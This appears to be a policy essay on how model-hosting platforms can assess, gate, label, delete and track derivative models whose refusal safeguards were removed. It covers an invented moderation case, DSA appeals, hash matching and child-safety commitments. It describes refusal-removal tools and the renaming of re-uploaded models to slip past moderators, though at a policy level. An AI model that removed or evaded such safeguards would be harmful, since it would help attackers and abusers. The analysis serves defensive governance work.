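There is little evidence on whether most users are researchers. 10a Labs classified 25% of the GitHub applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the other 75% ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. These figures neither support nor refute the claim that most users are researchers, because a researcher who downloads a model for an experiment seldom publishes an application. A language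 model made the classifications without human checks, and it could have misclassified tools for authorised security testing as malicious.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agrees with Weidmann that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. But he sees a clear risk in giving them away to everyone, and thinks Hugging Face should discuss its hosting policy. These views are compatible because security professionals can prove who they are to a host, and free distribution doesn't require anyone to do so.

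Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, and stresses that the person who releases a model loses control of it. In terms of the rule, she sets C₂ high because nobody can undo the error. Her argument is strong for the first release of a new ability, but weaker for the thirtieth altered copy of a model when people can already download and alter the original.

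Andrew Arditi's research helped establish how models refuse requests, and later tools for removing refusals drew on it. He told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He reportedly wants a middle course between complete developer control and almost no restrictions, in which researchers would look for ways to let users customise a model without removing every safeguard.

A commercial product released on 31 August 2026 shows what part of such a compromise might look like, though Arditi would hardly choose this form. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes an American start-up that altered GLM-5.3 to accept work on offensive hacking and security testing. The company says the model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were selling dangerous abilities without any oversight.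 No federal policy requires developers to include specific safeguards.

The product does show that an altered model can still refuse some requests. But once people can download the weights, a selective refusal is no harder to remove than any other, so Arditi's middle course would protect the public better on a company's own servers than on a hosting platform. Gomes warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative will push users towards channels that nobody monitors. His evidence is mostly about chip exports and employees who use banned AI tools, so it is only suggestive for model hosts. Still, it is a reason for a host that removes these models to let identified researchers and defenders apply for access to them.

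## Deciding, acting and hearing appeals

After gathering evidence, a host can do more than delete a model or leave it alone. This table lists its options from mild to severe, except for referral, which can accompany any of the others.

| Measure | Evidence that justifies it | Can the host undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | The uploader's own statement or a short refusal test | Yes, at once |
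| Removal from search | A refusal test, or a title that advertises misuse | Yes, at once |
| Gating | Missing safeguards together with a hazardous ability, in the upload or its parent | Yes, but people keep earlier downloads |
| Quarantine | A credible complaint that the host is still examining | Yes, if it is short |
| Deletion | A clear breach of a rule, or a demonstration that the host has repeated | Only if the host keeps a copy |
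| Account suspension | Repeated breaches or deliberate false statements | Yes, but users lose the account's other models in the meantime |
| Referral | A suspected crime, or a question the host can't answer itself | No, because it can't take back what it has disclosed |

### What each measure achieves

A label helps people who might otherwise use a model without knowing it lacks safeguards, but it also helps others find the model. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that a simple search for Hugging Face demos tagged "not safe for work" returned tools for undressing people.

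Removing a model from search makes it harder to find, and Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that this kind of friction reduces harm even when it can't prevent it. Part of their evidence is a comparison of two image generators. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers behind filters, and they know of no large-scale use of it to make intimate fakes of particular people. Stable Diffusion came out four months later with open weights, and such fakes soon spread. This is good evidence that openness mattered, but it doesn't show how much harm a host prevents by removing one of many open models from search.

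Gating keeps attackers out only if somebody verifies applicants' identities and their reasons for wanting access. One of the GLM-5.3 derivatives that Stokel-Walker found was gated, but users only had to accept conditions. An uploader who controls access may also approve every applicant.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report from the child-safety organisation Thorn, describes a stricter option. Civitai offers certain models only on its own servers, where people can use them through its filters but can't download them. A host that doesn't run models for its users can't do this.

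Quarantine, which PyPI uses for suspicious packages, should have an end date from the start, or it becomes deletion without a decision.

The host can refer a case to a government institute such as CAISI or AISI, which have the staff to test for hazardous capability. The parent model's developer may be able to supply test settings or explain an odd result, but it can't withdraw the derivative and may have a commercial interest in the outcome. If the host suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to inform the authorities promptly. These bodies may all be slow to respond, so the host still has to decide what to do with the model while it waits.

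When Hugging Face was deciding what to do about GPT-4chan in 2022, it did not yet have a content policy that covered such a case, according to Gorwa and Veale. The uploader therefore could not know which changes would have kept the model online. A host can avoid this by publishing its rules for each measure before it needs them.

### An invented case

Suppose someone complains that a merge with 32 billion weights "gives expert help with cyberattacks". The complainant identifies the exact file and says the model solved 23 of 50 tasks in a published hacking test. The uploader's description lists two parent models. Model A is a general coding model, and model B is a chat model whose uploader removed its safeguards.

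The host's rules require it to gate any model that lacks safeguards and solves at least a quarter of the tasks in this test. Staff time costs $60 an hour, and a rented processor large enough for the model costs $2.50 an hour. All the figures in this case except the processor price are invented.

| Day | Step | Staff time | Machine cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the complaint, save the page, write to both sides | 1 hour | none | The complaint lacks the parents' scores |
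| 1 | Compare the weights with both parents | 1 hour | none | Half A, half B, as the uploader stated |
| 2 | Look up the parents' test records | 2 hours | none | A solved 21 of 50 tasks, B solved 6 |
| 2 | Send 30 harmful requests to all three models | 3 hours | $10 | The merge refused 3, A refused 27, B refused 2 |
| 3–5 | Run the hacking test three times on the merge and on A | 8 hours | $150 | The merge succeeded in 66 of 150 attempts, A in 63 |
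| 6 | Find copies, decide and write the reasons | 3 hours | none | Gating |

The total cost is $1,240, including $1,080 for staff. The host leaves the merge up on the first day, when it has only an unchecked score. It quarantines the merge on the second day, after the refusal test, and lifts the quarantine four days later, when the gate is ready.

The merge has A's skill and B's tendency to answer. A scored 42% in the host's own test, which matches its published score, so the set-up was probably working. The merge scored 44%. The complainant was therefore right that the merge can help with attacks, but the uploader hasn't made a model that is meaningfully better at hacking than A.

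The host could have stopped after the second day. It already knew that the merge lacked safeguards and that one parent was good at hacking, and gating the merge at that point would have cost $610 in total. The hacking test doubled that cost, but it was worth running because merges sometimes lose a parent's skill, and without the test the host could have restricted a harmless model. A host without a securely isolated test machine would have had to stop after the second day.

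Gating is a modest protection here. A and B remain available, and anyone who knows how to merge models can combine them again without training a model. The gate keeps out people who can't do that. Deleting the merged model would keep out few others, and it would take the model away from researchers willing to identify themselves. The host also finds three compressed copies of the merge and gates those, since people could otherwise download them instead.

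### If the lineage is unclear or the test fails

Suppose the description names no parents, the uploader doesn't reply, and the comparison of weights is ambiguous. The host can't rely on A's record, so it has to run the hacking test on the merge. It checks the set-up by testing another model with a published score instead of A, which takes about the same compute. If the merge again refuses 3 of 30 requests and succeeds in 66 of 150 attempts, the host still gates it, because the rule depends on what the upload does. But the host must record the parents as unknown, and it can't say whether the uploader added any ability.

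A very high score would matter more in this situation. If the merge did far better than every open model the host could compare it with, the host couldn't attribute the ability to any public model. The host should then keep the merge in quarantine and refer it to an institute.

The test itself may fail. Suppose the lineage is clear, but the merge succeeds in only 10 attempts and A in only 12. A should have managed about 63, so the test was almost certainly set up wrongly. A second run costs another $150 plus staff time. If that fails too, the host has no measurement of the merge's ability, but it still has the refusal test and A's published score. Deletion would be hard to defend on that evidence, but the host could gate the merge provisionally, set a date for review, and tell the uploader that it has inferred the ability from a parent.

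If A had scored its usual 63 and the merge only 10, the result would have shown that the merge had lost most of A's skill. The host should then release the merge with a label about the missing safeguards.

The result can also be inconclusive. If the merge had succeeded in 75 attempts and A in 63, the gap would be 8 percentage points, or about 1.4 standard errors if every attempt were independent. The host couldn't tell whether merging had added ability, but it would gate the merge either way, so it would have no reason to run more attempts.

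### Reasons and appeals

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires every hosting service, whatever its size, to give the uploader a clear statement of reasons when it restricts content as illegal or against its terms. This applies to demotion as well as removal, so a host that hides a model from search owes the uploader an explanation too. The statement must give:

- what the host did, and for how long
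- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated tools
- the law or the clause of its terms that it applied
- how the uploader can contest the decision

In the invented case, the host would tell the uploader that it had gated a particular file until further notice under its rule on models without safeguards. It would also say that the file refused 3 of 30 harmful requests, whereas A refused 27, and that it succeeded in 66 of 150 attempts at a named test. The uploader can dispute each of these facts, unlike a bare statement that the host considers the model dangerous.

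Article 20 requires online platforms to accept free appeals for at least six months after a decision and forbids them from using software alone to decide those appeals. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in yearly turnover are generally exempt. The complainant can also appeal if the host leaves a model up. Either side can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding.

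It makes sense for someone other than the original moderator to hear the appeal and repeat only the disputed step. If the uploader says the host tested an old version or used the wrong settings, that person can repeat the refusal test for about $190. The uploader may also fix the problem by supplying a version that once again refuses harmful requests.

Portnoff and Simpson report that Civitai took down 282 models capable of producing child abuse imagery and restored 15 of them (about 5%) with mitigations. Their report doesn't give the number of uploaders who appealed, so readers can't infer from the 5% how often Civitai was wrong.

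### What to publish

Outsiders can check a decision if the host publishes the rule, the measure, the test's name and version, the settings, the number of attempts and the results for both the upload and the comparison model. They don't need the model's replies, which may contain working attack code. If the harmful requests came from a published set, the host can give their item numbers instead of printing the requests.

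The host can keep the replies and logs in a restricted file for evaluators whose identity it has verified. If it publishes a cryptographic hash of that file on the day it decides, an evaluator who sees the file a year later can confirm that nobody has altered it since.

Publishing a model's own hash warns potential victims if the file contains a trojan. But if some people want the model because it is dangerous, the hash can help them find another copy, as happened after Civitai banned models of real people. In that case, a host should give the hash to the uploader, the complainant and other hosts, and use a case number in public.

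### Models that come back

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after it changed its policy in May 2025, according to research that 404 Media cites. Volunteers organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face. The copies had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them, and moderators could not tell from their pages what the models were.

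Users found the copies on Hugging Face through a separate website, which linked to them when users entered a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its hash. Removing the copies from Hugging Face's search would have achieved nothing, because nobody was using that search to find them. 404 Media located the copies by entering the researchers' list of deleted models into the same website. Hugging Face could presumably have done the same with that list.

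Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its content policy at the time did not explicitly forbid models of real people, although it banned sexual content made without consent. So even a perfect match with a model that Civitai had banned would not have shown whether Hugging Face's rules required removing it.

A larger study shows that this was not an isolated case. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models from eight sites, all advertised for purposes that at least one major host prohibits or restricts. About 41% were copies that one site had taken from another.

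One of the eight sites is an archive with no published content policy. It listed 8,318 of the models, and Civitai had already removed 997 of those. Those 997 are 12% of the archive's models, or about 4% of all the models in the study. The abstract of *Monet* gives the 12% as if it applied to every model in the study.

Wang and colleagues also describe a mass migration to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. But the archive copies models from other sites, so the models may share that date because the archive imported them all at once, rather than because thousands of developers chose to move them. New models of this kind on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

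The archive mostly links to files stored on other sites, and it relies mainly on Hugging Face to preserve them. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had an empty description or none. Hugging Face depends heavily on users to report problems, and users are unlikely to report a repository whose contents aren't described. With so few accounts, Hugging Face could review them all by hand, though it shouldn't assume that everything they store breaks its rules.

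### Why an exact hash misses a re-saved copy

SHA-256, the hash function that Civitai uses, produces a 256-bit string. Two different files have practically no chance of producing the same string, so a host can find exact copies by comparing these strings, which takes almost no compute.

The function's designers also ensured that changing one bit of the file changes about half of the 256 bits in its hash, in no recognisable pattern. Comparing hashes therefore cannot distinguish a nearly identical copy of a model from an unrelated model.

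The hash covers the whole file, including the index and any notes stored with the weights. Saving a model in another format can therefore change the hash without changing any of the weights. People re-save and compress models for ordinary reasons, so a new hash isn't a sign of bad faith.

Weight fingerprints, like those of modelDNA, can recognise many such copies, but they can also match models that aren't copies, since a light fine-tune may resemble its parent more closely than a compressed copy does. Blocklisting a removed derivative's fingerprint might therefore also flag the permitted parent and other harmless models made from it. A host can safely handle exact matches automatically, but a moderator should compare each near match with both the removed model and its parent.

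Platforms that host image models would also need a different kind of fingerprint. Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on full language models, but about 95% of the models that Wang and colleagues collected are adapters.

### Sharing removals between hosts

Wang and colleagues propose that hosts share identifiers or hashes of models that break their rules, track copies, and tell each other about removals. This would have helped with exact copies of the models Civitai banned, and it requires very little computing power.

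The main difficulty is that hosts have different rules. Wang and colleagues counted a service as harmful if any of seven hosts prohibited or restricted it. Of the models in their study, 38% were included at least partly because they infringed intellectual property, a category that includes models of cartoon characters. A language model sorted the models by their descriptions, and in a check of 500, about 88% of the harm labels it assigned were correct. A host that deleted every model labeled harmful in this way would remove some that its own rules allow and others that were mislabeled.

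A shared entry should therefore include both the first host's finding and the rule that host applied, so that the second host can make its own decision.

People can also exploit automatic removal. Wang and colleagues found 12 models whose descriptions contained a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases unrelated to the models. The developers called this an anti-theft measure. They can search for the phrases to find unauthorised copies, and the phrases may cause strictly moderated sites to remove those copies. A competitor or government could similarly misuse a shared list by submitting entries about models it dislikes. Hosts can limit this by accepting entries only from each other and by letting uploaders appeal to the host that made the entry.

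### What hosts have promised on child safety

Hosts have made the most progress with shared lists in dealing with child sexual abuse material. In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on technology and society, published principles for AI companies. Companies that host other people's models promise to minimise the hosting of models that can generate such material and to set clear rules against them. They also promise to remove models built for that purpose from their platforms and search results, and to report on their progress.

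Thorn (2025) lists 11 companies that have signed the principles, including Civitai, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Hugging Face is not on the list, although the title page of the paper behind the principles, Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), names it as a contributor. Hugging Face has reason to be concerned about the problem. When Bouchaud and Semenzin logged requests to their non-working image tools on the platform for a week, 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, targeted a minor.

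Civitai is the signatory whose business is closest to Hugging Face's. When it confirms that a model breaks these rules, it removes the model and adds its hash to an internal list. It then blocks new uploads that match and checks its whole collection against the list every day. According to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), its reporting form requires evidence that the reported model produced the image in question. This is sensible because a complainant may not know which of several models someone used.

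By April 2025, Civitai had removed 258 models optimised to produce abuse imagery and blocked 380 attempts to upload such models. If the hash list caught most of those attempts, many uploaders don't alter the file, and exact matching is worth having despite its limits. But the figures came from Civitai, and Thorn didn't check them. An earlier summary listed more than 400 blocked uploads by October 2024, which is inconsistent with a later running total of 380, though Civitai said between the two reports that it was changing how it counted them.

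Invoke, which sells image-generation software, uses a list of model hashes that Thorn maintains. Thorn adds a model only after verifying that someone optimised it to produce abuse imagery. Invoke reported no attempts to upload a listed model to its paid service. That could mean nobody tried, or that people uploaded altered copies whose hashes weren't on the list. Invoke has no data from the free version that people run on their own computers.

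Civitai had not kept its promise to assess models before hosting them. It said it lacked automated methods and enough hardware, and it hoped to launch a test system later in 2025. Legal limits on generating abuse imagery also restrict what such a system could do. Moderation already took about a quarter of the company's development time and nearly 20% of its payroll. A smaller host could copy the hash list for far less, but it probably couldn't afford to develop a testing system alone.

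Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, calls hosting and search "untapped chokepoints" and finds that model hosts don't consistently evaluate uploads before hosting them. Thorn then worked with AISI on a more detailed protocol, which Thorn (2025) announced that December. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the protocol covers monitoring, access controls and response processes for both developers and hosts. The latest progress report covers only the year to April 2025, so it can't show whether the protocol has changed what hosts do.

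Cyberattack models have no equivalent of Thorn's list. Almost everyone agrees that hosts should remove a model optimised to produce child abuse imagery, so one organisation can verify that a model is of this kind and others can act on the result. For a similar list of models that are good at hacking, hosts would need to agree on a test and a cutoff score, and decide what to do about parent models with the same ability.
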